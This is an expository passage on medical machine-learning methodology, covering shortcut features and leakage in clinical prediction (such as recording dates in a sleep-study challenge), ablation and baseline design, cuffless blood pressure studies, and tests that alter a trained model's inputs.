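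| Severe liver disease | 0.946 | 0.941 | 0.884 |

Training the network to predict death removed very little of the information about these traits. Deleting the age column from an intensive-care model would therefore not guarantee that its predictions no longer depend on age.

Liao and Voldman also supplied the 18 traits to a network that predicted the SOFA score. The root mean squared error stayed at 1.69 or 1.70 points wherever in the network they added the traits. They take this as further evidence that the time series already contained the traits. Alternatively, the traits may add little to a forecast of organ failure once the network has recent measurements, whether or not it can infer the traits.

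A trait can be read from a network even if the network's predictions do not use it. A doctor would also want a model to detect some traits. Severe liver disease, for example, affects the risk of death, so a network that detects it from blood tests is using the signal well. Detecting the disease becomes a shortcut only if the network treats the patient as a typical case and ignores evidence that they are getting better or worse.

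Liao and Voldman propose a network that stores sex, age or race in a separate part of its representation so that developers can discard that part. This may protect the traits developers name, but it leaves any others unprotected.

### What the timing of tests reveals

Hospital records also contain traces of what the staff were thinking. A blood test in the middle of the night suggests that a doctor was worried, even if the result is normal.

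Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured this effect in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of doctors' orders predicted three-year survival more accurately than the test results did.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) went further and trained deep networks without any test results. The networks used data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, limited to demographic details, information available at admission and, for some networks, first-day charges. A charge shows that staff did something, such as a scan or a blood test, but not what they found. The networks with first-day charges performed nearly as well as published models that used full medical records. A model that has the measurements but performs no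 better than these networks may be learning mainly from what clinicians decided to do.

A sequence network can learn testing habits without a column that counts the tests. Developers often arrange a record by the hour and repeat the last value until a new one arrives. A potassium value that changes every two hours must come from frequent tests, while one that stays exactly the same all day probably comes from a single test. Many networks also receive a marker for each hour without a measurement, which makes the testing pattern easier to detect.

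Testing frequency can change during a stay, but the number of tests in a fixed window, such as the first 24 hours, is a single number per patient and works like any other summary. Doctors tend to test sicker patients more often, so this count usually agrees with the measurements. A high overall score therefore does not show whether a model used the count or the measurements.

### A sleep study in which the date predicts the diagnosis

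The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge is a competition in which the organisers train each team's program and score it on hidden data. The 2026 task, described in PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies* (2026), was to predict whether a patient would be diagnosed with cognitive impairment one to six years after a sleep study. The programs received basic demographic data and a recording of one night's brain waves, eye movements, breathing and other signals. Three American institutions supplied the training data, a fourth supplied the hidden validation data, and a fifth supplied the final test data.

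The main score is an age-conditioned AUROC. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive patient above a random negative patient of about the same age:

P(z_i ≥ z_j | x_i = 1, x_j = 0, |a_i − a_j| ≤ 2)

Here z is the model's prediction, x is 1 for positive patients and 0 for negative ones, and a is the patient's age in years. When PhysioNet (2026) launched the official phase, the organisers explained that older patients are more likely to have cognitive impairment and that they wanted to reward programs for identifying it in younger patients.

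In *Predicting Future Cognitive Impairment Using Whole-Night Sleep-Derived Outcomes*, Ehrlich, Bäcker and colleagues describe a model they entered that used the raw signals and demographic data. On the hidden validation set, its ordinary AUROC was 0.785 and its age-conditioned AUROC was 0.612, so much of its apparent performance came from ranking older patients above younger ones.

Comparing patients of similar age does not control for other summaries. In *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset*, an abstract for the 2026 Computing in Cardiology conference, Williams tested the recording date, a summary with no medical meaning. The method ranked the dates within each hospital and gave later recordings a higher risk, without learning from the outcomes. Williams compared it with several kinds of model, including neural networks that analysed six brain-wave and two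 eye-movement signals in 30-second segments.

| Method | Age-conditioned AUROC, cross-hospital | Age-conditioned AUROC, hidden validation |
|---|---|---|
| Recording date alone | 0.799 | 0.751 |
| Raw-signal models | 0.683 to 0.701 | 0.501 to 0.556 |
| Best official entry | not reported | 0.752 |

The date did as well as the best entry because of how the organisers defined the two groups. Positive patients had a first diagnosis between one and six years after the study. Negative patients had at least six years (2,192 days) of follow-up without a diagnosis, so their studies had to be older.

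Suppose a hospital's records run from January 2014 to December 2024 and it carries out sleep studies at a steady rate. Patients can count as negative only if their study took place by the end of 2018, but they can count as positive with a study as late as 2023, since a diagnosis a year later is enough. If diagnoses are equally likely at any time from one to six years after the study, a third of the positive patients had their study after 2018. Ranking patients by study date, latest first, puts that third above all the negatives and does no better than chance for the rest. The study date alone therefore gives an AUROC of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.67.

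PhysioNet had shifted each patient's dates by a random amount of up to a year in either direction to protect privacy. This blurs the order of the studies, but differences of several years remain detectable. When Williams removed the timing related to follow-up, the score for the date fell from 0.690 to 0.527, close to chance, which supports the explanation. The abstract does not specify which recordings these two figures come from or give margins of error.

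The date would be useless in a clinic, because all the patients who have a sleep study this week have nearly the same date, and nobody yet knows how long their follow-up will be. The date predicts the label only because it contains information about the years after the study, which makes it a form of leakage. Requiring positive patients to have had their study at least six years before the records end would remove the advantage in the example above, but it would also discard a third of those patients.

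### Did the other entries use the date?

Williams's result shows that a program could have done well by using the date, but it does not show that the leading programs did so. One entry that may have used the date, described by Xu in *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography*, scored 0.748 on hidden validation. Its last step combined the predictions of several models with the time the database created the record. But the program returned an earlier version if it ran out of time, and the organisers did not send back the fitted model, so Xu cannot tell whether the version they scored used the date. Xu recommends testing the program without it.

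A high score was also possible without the date as an input. In *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG*, Cha, Choi and Cho combined a network for raw EEG with a second model that used demographic data and features calculated from the EEG and sleep stages. The combination scored 0.736 on hidden validation. They did not report hidden scores for either model alone, so the raw EEG may have contributed little. When they held out each training hospital in turn, the average score was 0.675 for the raw EEG network, 0.688 for the second model and 0.694 for the combination.

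The low scores of Williams's raw-signal models on hidden data are therefore poor evidence that sleep signals contain nothing useful. They do fit a wider pattern in which models trained on raw recordings lose accuracy at a new hospital. The raw-signal model of Ehrlich and colleagues scored 0.804 on new patients from the training hospitals and 0.612 on hidden validation. Their logistic regression on demographic data and sleep summaries rose from 0.662 to 0.703.

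A raw-signal model might have learned to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia network did with chest X-rays. In Cha and colleagues' data, 6.5% of patients were positive at one training hospital, 9.8% at another and 16.3% at the third. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an ordinary AUROC of about 0.56, so this could explain only part of the drop. The model might also have estimated the date from changes in equipment over the years, but Ehrlich and colleagues did not test for this.

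Scores on hospitals held out during development did not reliably predict which model would do best at the hidden one. In *Rank Inversion in PSG Model Selection under Leave-One-Site-Out Evaluation*, Nagaputra, Sheng and colleagues compared three of their own systems. The system that scored highest when they held out each training hospital in turn (0.662) scored lowest on hidden validation (0.563). They caution that three systems are too few for a general conclusion. They note that teams could use the validation scores to choose between their entries, so only the fifth hospital provides an independent test.

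### Screening a dataset for implicit summaries

Williams had to think of the recording date before testing it. *Data AUDIT* (2023) offers a more systematic way to look for such attributes in medical images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends it to other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT. Both methods score each recorded attribute, such as age, hospital or scanner type, on utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. G-AUDIT plots the two scores against each other, and the attributes that score high on both are the most likely shortcuts.

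A common way to measure the information is

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the training data for the sleep challenge, knowing the hospital removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. Even if a network could identify the hospital perfectly, that attribute would have low utility.

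Patient identity is at the other extreme, because knowing the patient removes all uncertainty about the diagnosis if each patient has only one. Experiments by Ugail and colleagues suggest that identity is highly detectable in EEG. Under a subject-wise split, it is just as detectable but doesn't help the model diagnose the test patients, because the model never learned their diagnoses in training. An audit that treats identity as an attribute must therefore account for the split.

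The recording date has high utility in the sleep data, but its detectability depends on the model's input. A program can read the date directly from the file, but a network given brain waves alone could infer it only if something about the recordings changed over time, such as the electrodes or the filter settings.

The ranking provides hypotheses about a dataset, but developers still have to find out how a trained model uses that data. Age would rank high in most hospital datasets, although using it is often reasonable. The method can also rank only attributes that someone recorded. If a hospital replaced its electrodes without recording the change, the new electrodes could affect a model's predictions but would not appear in the plot.

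## Comparing models trained with and without the signal

A data audit can identify an attribute that would make a good shortcut, but it can't measure how much the signal would improve a model that already has that attribute. Developers usually measure this by retraining the model without some of its inputs and comparing the scores. Researchers call this an ablation, but they also use the word for altering the inputs of a model that has already been trained, which measures how much that model relies on those inputs.

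Many studies compare only two models, one trained with the signal and one without. Any difference between their scores could have several explanations, and comparing three more models can rule out some of them.

### Five models

1. A constant predicts the same value for every patient, usually the mean of the training data.
2. The personal baseline predicts each patient's own usual value.
3. The summary model uses all the summary features, such as the patient's average, age and number of past records.
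4. The signal model uses only the raw signal.
5. The combined model uses everything.

Suppose again that users' average cycle lengths explain 80% of the variance in cycle length in a period app, and that nightly temperatures explain 30% of the rest. The constant explains nothing, and the personal baseline explains 80%. The summary model also explains 80% if age and the other summaries add nothing. A combined model that makes good use of its inputs explains 86%. With a year of temperatures, the signal model could estimate each user's usual cycle length and come close to 86%. If the temperatures revealed only how far a cycle departs from the user's average, and not the average itself, the signal model would explain 6%.

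The improvement from the constant to the personal baseline measures how much patients differ from one another, so it isn't evidence that the signal helps. The further improvement from the summary model is often small, but leaving that model out can overstate the signal's value, because age and other summaries can correct a personal average based on only a few cycles.

The difference in score between the combined model and the summary model estimates V, the value added by the signal. A difference of zero could mean either that the signal is redundant or that the combined model neglected it. The true V is never negative, so a combined model that scores clearly below the summary model has been badly trained, perhaps because it overfitted.

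If the signal model beats the constant, the signal carries some information about the outcome, though that information may be only the patient's usual level. If the signal model does worse than the summary model, that isn't evidence that the signal adds nothing to the summary. In the example, the signal model could explain 6% of the variation in the outcome and the summary model 80%, and adding temperatures to the averages would still remove 30% of the remaining error.

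If the signal model beats the combined model, that is direct evidence that the combined model neglected the signal, because both models had access to it. Shah and colleagues saw this on artificial data, where their networks were more accurate without the simple feature than with it. This will rarely happen with clinical data, because a signal alone usually predicts much worse than a patient's average.

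In such cases, developers can keep the summary model's predictions fixed and train a sixth model, a network that predicts the remaining errors from the signal. If this lowers the error on new patients when the combined model did not, the signal contained useful information that the combined model missed.

### Making the comparison fair

The way researchers train a model can matter more than the inputs they give it. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025) trained networks on hospital records, using a language model to turn the description of each event into numbers. When they trained a small language model along with the rest of the network, the AUROC for predicting death within a year of discharge was 0.711. When they froze the language model, the AUROC was 0.811 with the same inputs. In their main model, removing every measured value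 from the record lowered the AUROC on the same task by only 0.023. If researchers train a signal model more carefully than a summary model, a difference in performance could therefore come from the training rather than the signal.

Equal tuning gives each model the same number of attempts to find good settings. The settings themselves can differ, since a learning rate that suits a few summaries may be too low for a weak signal. The number of attempts matters because the best of many attempts looks good partly by chance. Al Attrach and colleagues tried ten versions of one learnable way to represent time and several versions of another. The best version for each task raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.006, but no improvement remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

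The models should also have similar capacity, so that one does not perform better merely because it is larger. In *FemWear*, Wang and Li gave four networks about 1.98 million trainable parameters each, along with the same inputs, training schedule and number of steps. This rules out several alternative explanations, but a fixed schedule can leave a slower learner undertrained. A summary model with only a few inputs would also be prone to overfitting with two million parameters. It makes more sense to let developers choose each network's size from the same range.

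Training also involves chance. A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, and a different seed can give a noticeably different score. Researchers therefore train each model with several seeds. The spread in scores across seeds shows whether a difference between models would persist after retraining, but not whether it would hold for other patients, because every run uses the same patients.

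Researchers comparing two models need an interval for the difference in their scores, computed over patients. They can draw patients at random with replacement, keep all of each patient's observations together, and calculate the difference on the resulting group. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution of differences, and the middle 95% is the interval. Wang and Li use 2,000 repetitions.

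Treating every observation as independent would make the interval much too narrow. If each patient contributes m observations, and the gains on two observations from the same patient have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average gain is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The menstrual data in *FemWear* cover 5,546 days from 42 people, an average of 132 days each. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the factor is about 7.6, so the 5,546 days contain about as much information as 730 independent days.

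The models must also make predictions for the same observations. If a sensor fails when the wearer moves, for instance, the remaining observations will come from quieter moments, when the outcome is probably easier to predict. A signal model scored only on those moments would have an advantage over a baseline scored on the whole day.

### The Aurora project

A cuffless blood pressure monitor combines a calibration reading from an ordinary cuff, which is a strong summary, with a signal whose value is uncertain. Aurora, a Microsoft research project, tested how well several wearable signals could estimate blood pressure. Mieloszyk, Twede and colleagues report its results for 1,125 people aged 21 to 85, with and without high blood pressure, in *A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography for Cuffless Measurement*.

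The devices recorded movement, the heart's electrical activity, and the pulse, which they measured by tonometry and photoplethysmography (PPG). Tonometry uses a pressure sensor held against the artery at the wrist. PPG, which most smartwatches use, measures how much light the tissue absorbs as blood pulses through it. According to *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, which reuses the data, participants visited the laboratory twice, at least 24 hours apart. Between visits, some wore an automatic cuff that took a reading every 30 minutes while they were awake and every hour at night.

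Mieloszyk and colleagues calculated features from each signal, trained models on different groups of features, and compared the models with baselines. Tonometry features did best. Their errors are listed below in mmHg, with the mean error followed by the standard deviation.

| Setting | Systolic pressure | Diastolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.32 ± 9.8 | 0.54 ± 7.7 |
| 24-hour average | 0.86 ± 8.7 | 0.75 ± 5.9 |

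The mean errors are close to zero because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the standard deviations are more informative. If the errors are roughly normal, about three in ten systolic estimates in the laboratory were wrong by more than 10 mmHg.

Even so, we cannot tell from the figure of 9.8 whether the waveform contributed anything. Suppose a wearer's systolic pressure varies around its average with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, and readings a day apart are independent. A device that always repeated its calibration reading would have errors with a standard deviation of 7√2, or about 9.9 mmHg. We need a baseline tested on the same people to distinguish such a device from one that tracks the wearer's pressure.

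Published accounts of Aurora differ on the result of that comparison. Microsoft's *Aurora* page and the study itself both state that tonometry features performed better than the other feature groups and the baselines. But *The Microsoft Research Aurora Project* (Mukkamala, Shroff and colleagues, 2022) calls the overall results "clear-cut negative". An MDedge news report, *cuffless blood pressure monitors still numbers game*, goes further and says Microsoft found that the devices' readings add nothing to the baseline model.

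These statements conflict less than they seem to. Tonometry may have narrowly beaten the baselines while the other signals did not, and a device can beat a baseline and still be too inaccurate for medical use. *Developing technologies to assess vascular ageing* notes that Aurora's errors exceeded the limits in current guidelines one day after calibration. Mieloszyk and colleagues also mention that tonometry had "limited availability". If some measurements lacked tonometry features, its advantage is meaningful only if they scored the baselines on the same measurements.

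Accounts of what the baseline contained also differ. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* (Garrett, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the initial calibration plus the time of day, while *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* (Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as demographic data only. This matters because a calibrated device could beat a baseline of age and sex through the cuff reading alone, but to beat a baseline that already includes the cuff reading, it must gain something from the waveform or another sensor.

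The first description fits the negative verdict better. Estimates made without a cuff reading usually have much larger errors than 9.8 mmHg. In a study of 1,249 people by Xing and colleagues, which Garrett and colleagues review, the standard deviation of the systolic error before calibration was 13.6 mmHg for younger people and 15.5 mmHg for older ones, even with a pulse signal. Aurora's models would probably have beaten a purely demographic baseline easily, which would make it odd to call the results clearly negative. However, Mieloszyk and colleagues refer to "baselines", so each description could be correct for a different comparison.

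The published summary of the study also doesn't show how large the tonometry gain is, because it gives the errors of the tonometry models but not those of the baselines. A model could be "superior" by 0.1 mmHg or by 3 mmHg. Aurora is good evidence that wrist devices of this kind are inaccurate a day after calibration, but "superior" without a number can't be used to estimate V.

Other results from Aurora are consistent with a strong dependence on the calibration reading. The spread of the systolic errors fell by 15% to 20% when Mieloszyk and colleagues included only measurements taken in the posture used for calibration. A model that relied on the calibration reading would show this pattern, because pressure at the wrist and in the arteries changes when a person stands up or lies down. But changes in posture also distort the pulse signal, so a model that made full use of the waveform could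 show it too.

### Why a waveform might add little

There are physiological reasons to expect a small V. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Wearable Blood Pressure Monitoring in Resource-Limited Settings*, point out that more than 95% of the light a PPG sensor detects comes from tissue that does not pulsate. They also explain that small blood vessels widen and narrow for reasons of their own, which can counteract the changes that blood pressure causes in the signal. A pulse wave could therefore look much the same at two different pressures. Zhang and colleagues write the general estimate as

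BP = f(x, Φ)

where x is the measured signal and Φ stands for constants specific to the person, which come from calibration. The signal reflects pressure only indirectly, so f needs Φ to give an absolute value. This makes some reliance on the calibration reading unavoidable, and the open question is how much f changes when x does.

Studies of calibration often don't show how much the pulse wave adds. In the study by Xing and colleagues, calibration reduced the standard deviation of the systolic error from 13.6 to 9.5 mmHg in younger people and from 15.5 to 11.2 mmHg in older people. This compares a model that uses only the pulse wave with one that also uses a cuff reading, so it measures the value of the cuff reading. To measure the value of the pulse wave, they would also need the error of the cuff reading alone.

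The interval between calibration and testing also affects the results. Garrett and colleagues list their earlier study of 30 people who wore an optical blood-flow sensor. The average systolic error was 2.26 mmHg when the training and test data could come from the same session, and 9.85 mmHg when they measured people again several weeks later. A model tested within the same session can do well by learning the person's pressure on that day.

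*Beyond the Cuff* uses no calibration and includes more baselines than most studies. It covers 668,080 pairs of wrist PPG recordings and cuff readings from 32,152 people in Europe, and compares PPG models with four simpler models. These use heart rate alone; age alone; age, sex and body mass index; or those three plus heart rate. The last model is particularly useful because heart rate is easy to calculate from a pulse wave, so a network that beats the third model may have learned only to measure heart rate. The study has no personal baseline, although the data would allow one, with about 21 readings per person.

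The strongest evidence that a wrist signal can follow changes in blood pressure comes from Hongyo and colleagues, who studied a device that uses age, height and weight but no cuff reading. Patients with high blood pressure wore it for 24 hours along with an automatic cuff, and 78 of the 92 completed the study. The researchers used the readings from each device to calculate how far each patient's pressure fell between waking and sleeping hours. The new device met the European Society of Hypertension's criteria, which require the two sets of falls to have a correlation of at least 0.70 and the differences between them to have a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg.

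A model that used only age, height and weight would predict no fall. If it also knew when patients were asleep, it could subtract a typical amount at night, but it would still have to use the same three summaries to predict which patients have large falls. It is unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.70 that way, so something in the sensor data probably did vary with the size of patients' falls. That may not have been the pulse wave, because the device also measures movement, posture and skin temperature, and the study did not retrain a model without the pulse wave. The device's manufacturer employs at least one of the authors and produced the estimates, but university researchers matched the estimates with the cuff readings and did the statistics.

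Regulators have so far concentrated on accuracy. A spokesman for the US Food and Drug Administration told MDedge that makers of cuff-calibrated devices must specify how long their readings stay accurate and provide tests over that period. The agency added that its testing differs from Aurora's. The requirement is sensible, but a device that repeats its calibration reading can also meet it if the test subjects' blood pressure hardly changes.

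### Removing times and values from hospital records

With hospital records, researchers can make a finer comparison by removing one part of the signal and keeping the rest. In the main model of Al Attrach and colleagues, each event in a patient's record has a code (such as a potassium test or the end of an infusion), a time and sometimes a measured value. The network converts each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Al Attrach and colleagues retrained the model on MIMIC-IV data without times, without values, and without times or values, using ten seeds for each version. The average AUROCs were as follows.

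| Outcome | All three | No times | No values | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.802 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.762 |
| Death within a year of discharge | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.688 |

Removing the times made no significant difference to any outcome, but this does not show that the course of events over time is irrelevant. The network is a Transformer that also receives each event's position in the sequence, so the version without times still has the order of two lactate tests, but not whether they were one hour or twelve hours apart. Even the interval may be partly recoverable, because if a ward records vital signs every hour, the number of events between two tests roughly indicates the time between them. To test the value of order, researchers would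 have to remove the positions as well, or shuffle each patient's events before retraining.

The measured values mattered for predicting death, where removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.023 to 0.031. For readmission, the AUROC fell by only 0.004, which was not significant. The version with codes alone had an AUROC 0.011 lower on readmission, a difference that was significant only before correction for multiple comparisons.

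A model that scores highly from codes alone may still be using information about the patient's physiology, because the codes record what staff did and staff respond to measurements. An infusion of potassium chloride, for example, suggests that the patient's potassium was low, even if the network never sees the test result. The measured values may therefore add little to the codes when predicting readmission.

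For the first two outcomes, the network with codes alone scored 0.007 to 0.008 higher than the network with codes and times. Adding the times could not make the best possible rule worse, so the loss probably came from training. Al Attrach and colleagues suggest that times without values act as noise. If training can lower a score by 0.007 in one comparison, the differences of 0.001 to 0.005 from removing the times are too small to show that the times are redundant. The significance tests compared seeds, so they do not measure how much the results would vary with other patients.

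### Summaries calculated from the signal

Some studies of hospital records compare models given a sequence with models given summaries of it. These comparisons test the form in which a model receives information more than whether the signal contains any. Johnson and colleagues, for example, used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict death. All of their models received markers for which measurements staff had taken and fixed traits such as age.

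| Model | Measurements it received | AUROC (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Latest hour only | 0.863 ± 0.008 |
| Logistic regression | All 24 hours | 0.867 ± 0.012 |
| Logistic regression | Latest hour and summaries over fixed periods | 0.882 ± 0.006 |
| Logistic regression | Latest hour and summaries over learned periods | 0.887 ± 0.006 |
| LSTM | All 24 hours in sequence | 0.900 ± 0.022 |

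Giving the regression 23 more hours of measurements raised its score by only 0.004, while giving it summaries of those same hours raised it by 0.024. The earlier hours did hold useful information, but a regression on hourly values cannot calculate, for example, how many hours a patient's oxygen saturation was below a threshold. Johnson and colleagues let the training procedure choose the thresholds and the period that each summary covered. The model learned to use the number of hours, from the tenth onwards, in which oxygen saturation was below about 92%.

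The LSTM scored 0.013 higher than the best regression, but its standard error over five splits of the data was larger than that difference. It is therefore unclear whether the sequence contains anything useful that the summaries miss. The comparison also cannot show how much the measurements add to the fixed traits, because every model used measurements. A model trained on the fixed traits alone would be a useful addition, since age had the largest coefficient of any feature in the regression with learned summaries.

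Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Longitudinal Data in Electronic Health Record and Genetic Data*, found an advantage in keeping more detail about time. They used seven years of records from 109,490 patients to predict who would have a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, in the following ten years. They gave one set of models the minimum, maximum, median and standard deviation of each measurement over all seven years, and another set the same four numbers for each year.

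A standard clinical risk equation had an AUROC of 0.732, and machine-learning models given the same risk factors scored between 0.738 and 0.751. Using the seven-year summaries raised the range to 0.765 to 0.782. With yearly features, logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network scored between 0.781 and 0.790. Moving from the standard risk factors to the richer summaries therefore raised the best AUROC by 0.031, and moving to yearly features raised it by another 0.008.

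The yearly features are themselves summaries of twelve months, so this study does not compare summaries with a raw signal. It does suggest that a seven-year summary loses some information about timing, much of which may concern how recent an event was. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the yearly features by importance for the boosted trees, most of the leading ones came from 2006, the last year before the prediction period, including aspirin use, the highest systolic pressure and a diagnosis of hypertension. A model with the seven-year summaries and a second set for 2006 alone might have done just as well. Testing one would have shown whether the trend over the earlier years added anything.

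The neural networks had no measurable advantage over the boosted trees. Zhao and colleagues suggest that yearly features preserve too little of the sequence for the networks to use. Missing years leave even less of the sequence, because the team filled each gap with the patient's measurement from the nearest date. A patient with a single cholesterol test would therefore appear to have had the same level for seven years.

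### One day or a longer history

*FemWear* tests whether a history of wearable data gives better predictions than the most recent day alone. Wang and Li compared a network that received only the latest observed day with three that processed a sequence of days. All four networks had the same size and training schedule, and each predicted 63 outcomes, including menstrual phase, symptoms, mood, sleep and pregnancy. Of these outcomes, 33 came from studies of women's health.

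| Model | Average loss over three seeds (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Latest day only | 0.7736 ± 0.0085 |
| *FemWear* | 0.7691 ± 0.0027 |
| Shared gated recurrent unit | 0.7681 ± 0.0058 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.7689 ± 0.0093 |

*FemWear* did better than the latest-day network on 43 of the 63 outcomes, including 23 of the 33 in women's health. But its average loss was only 0.6% lower, and no difference between any two networks was consistently significant. The plain recurrent network did slightly better than *FemWear*. The history therefore helped only a little, if at all. When Wang and Li deleted the latest seven observed days, median performance fell by 18.0%, compared with 1.3% when they deleted a seven-day stretch chosen without regard to recency. This fits the latest-day network's good performance.

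But the latest day is still part of the signal, so the comparison measures what the earlier days add, not how much wearable data adds to what the app already knows about a user. The average over 63 outcomes could also hide a larger benefit for some of them. A single night's temperature is hard to interpret without the user's normal level, so the history should matter more for predicting a period than for estimating last night's sleep.

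Wang and Li's results for menstrual outcomes come from another comparison, between *FemWear* and the general wearable model they built it from. They tested both models first on a fixed group of six participants, then on each of the 42 participants in turn, training on the others each time.

| Outcome | Change with six test participants | Change with all 42 in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Menstrual phase | +8.2% | −1.1% |
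| Period within 24 hours | −3.4% | +2.9% |
| Period within 72 hours | +1.8% | +6.4% |

Two of the three changes reversed direction, and in the larger test no interval lay entirely above zero after correction for multiple comparisons. Six participants appear to be too few to judge such a model, no matter how many days of data each contributes. Both models used the wearable data, so even a reliable gain would have shown only that specialised training helps.

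The most useful comparison is missing. Wang and Li scored the two period forecasts by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the model issues more of them. A model that guesses at random scores about the proportion of positive days. If cycles last about 28 days, that is 0.036 for predicting a period within 24 hours. *FemWear* scored 0.040 in the larger test and 0.081 in the smaller one.

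A calendar rule that ranks each day by how long ago the last period began would probably do much better. If all users' cycles averaged 28 days with a standard deviation of 3 days, the rule would score about 0.33. With a standard deviation of 6 days, it would still score about 0.2. The rule needs the date of the last period, which *FemWear* did not receive but which users of a period app normally enter. A model combining that date with the user's average cycle length and her wearable data would have to beat the calendar rule before anyone could credit the temperatures with improving the forecast.

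## Changing the inputs of a trained model

Developers can test whether a period app's trained network uses temperatures by altering the temperatures it receives, without retraining it, and checking whether its predictions change. Retraining the app without temperatures doesn't show whether the network already on a user's phone uses them.

Changing the inputs can affect networks differently even when they perform equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes 100 language models that rated how similar two sentences were and differed only in their random seeds. All of them agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. The researchers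 also altered the time of day and the laboratory orders in test records to compare 15 networks that predicted acute kidney injury about equally well.

### Four changes to the inputs

One test is to replace each series with its own mean. If every night's temperature becomes the user's average temperature, the network still receives her usual level but no changes from night to night. If its predictions stay the same, it was using at most the level. If they change, it was using something about the variation, though the test doesn't show what.

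Shuffling the time order keeps every value, and therefore the mean, the extremes and the number of nights above any threshold. If the predictions change, the network depends on order. If they don't, the network may still use the signal. For example, it could date ovulation by counting warm nights, and shuffling doesn't change that count. On day 26, a user who ovulated on day 21 has had only a few warm nights, while one who ovulated on day 15 has had about ten.

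Developers can also swap summaries between patients. Suppose they replace a user's average cycle length of 28 days with another user's average of 32. On day 5, when the temperatures are not yet informative, a good forecast should move by about four days. On day 26, after a clear rise in temperature, it should hardly move, because the date of ovulation matters far more than the average. If it still moves by four days, the network relies too heavily on the average. If the forecast never moves on any day, the network doesn't use the average it is given, but it may still estimate the usual cycle length from past temperatures.

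The most direct test is to swap signals between patients with similar summaries. If the summaries differ, the result is hard to interpret, because a year of temperatures also reveals the donor's usual cycle length. The forecast could change because the donor's cycles are normally longer, even if the network does not use this month's late ovulation.

Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, applied two of these ideas to an LSTM that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They swapped each of its 76 input series between unmatched patients, which significantly increased the error for 31 of the series. They then searched for the hours that mattered most in each series, which were nearly always the later ones, and shuffled the values within those hours. The order of the values mattered for some series, so the network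 had probably learned some trends.

To check the result, Sood and Craven retrained the network on only those 31 series and hours. Its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original. Twenty networks trained on 31 randomly chosen series and windows still averaged 0.801, which suggests that the measurements carry much of the same information. The original network may also have used some of the other 45 series, because the test counts a series only if exchanging it makes the predictions worse, not if it merely changes them.

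### How far a prediction follows the signal

In an invented example, two users both have an average cycle of 28 days. One ovulated at her usual time this month. The other's temperature rose late, which implies that her next period will start on day 34. Developers replace the first user's temperatures with the second user's and leave her other inputs alone. They can then calculate a signal-following score:

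(prediction − date implied by the summary) / (date implied by the signal − date implied by the summary)

If the network predicts day 28.3, the score is (28.3 − 28)/(34 − 28) = 0.05, so the late rise had almost no effect on the prediction. If it predicts day 33, the score is 0.83.

When the temperature rise is faint, the best forecast lies between the two dates, so a score of 1 is not always the goal. Developers also need the prediction from before the swap. If the network already predicted day 28.3 with the first user's own temperatures, the swap changed nothing, and even the score of 0.05 is too high. The score is also unstable when the two dates are close together. If the signal implied day 29, an error of half a day would change the score by 0.5.

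Developers should therefore choose pairs whose signals imply clearly different dates. *Perceptual Score* (2021) instead swaps one kind of input at random between test examples and measures the loss of accuracy. *SHAPE* (2022) shows that this loss also reflects how strongly the kinds of input are correlated in the dataset, and that swaps within a class and swaps between classes can have opposite effects that cancel out. In a period app, if nine cycles in ten last 28 days and the tenth lasts 35, only 18% of random swaps replace one kind of cycle with the other, so the average effect would be small even for a network that followed the temperatures perfectly.

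A random swap can also raise error by more than V, the value the signal adds. Suppose again that users' averages explain 80% of the variance in cycle length and temperatures explain another 6%. A network that uses both correctly has a squared error of 14% of the variance. Retraining without temperatures raises this to 20%. Swapping the temperatures at random raises it to 26%, an increase of twice V, because the network loses the correct adjustment and also makes a wrong one. Theorems in Hooker and Mentch (2019), *Please Stop Permuting Features*, imply the same factor of two for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs.

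### Inputs unlike anything in training

Altered inputs may be so unusual that the network's response reveals little about its normal behaviour. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a permuted dataset that contains retired children. A month of perfectly flat temperatures is similarly unrealistic.

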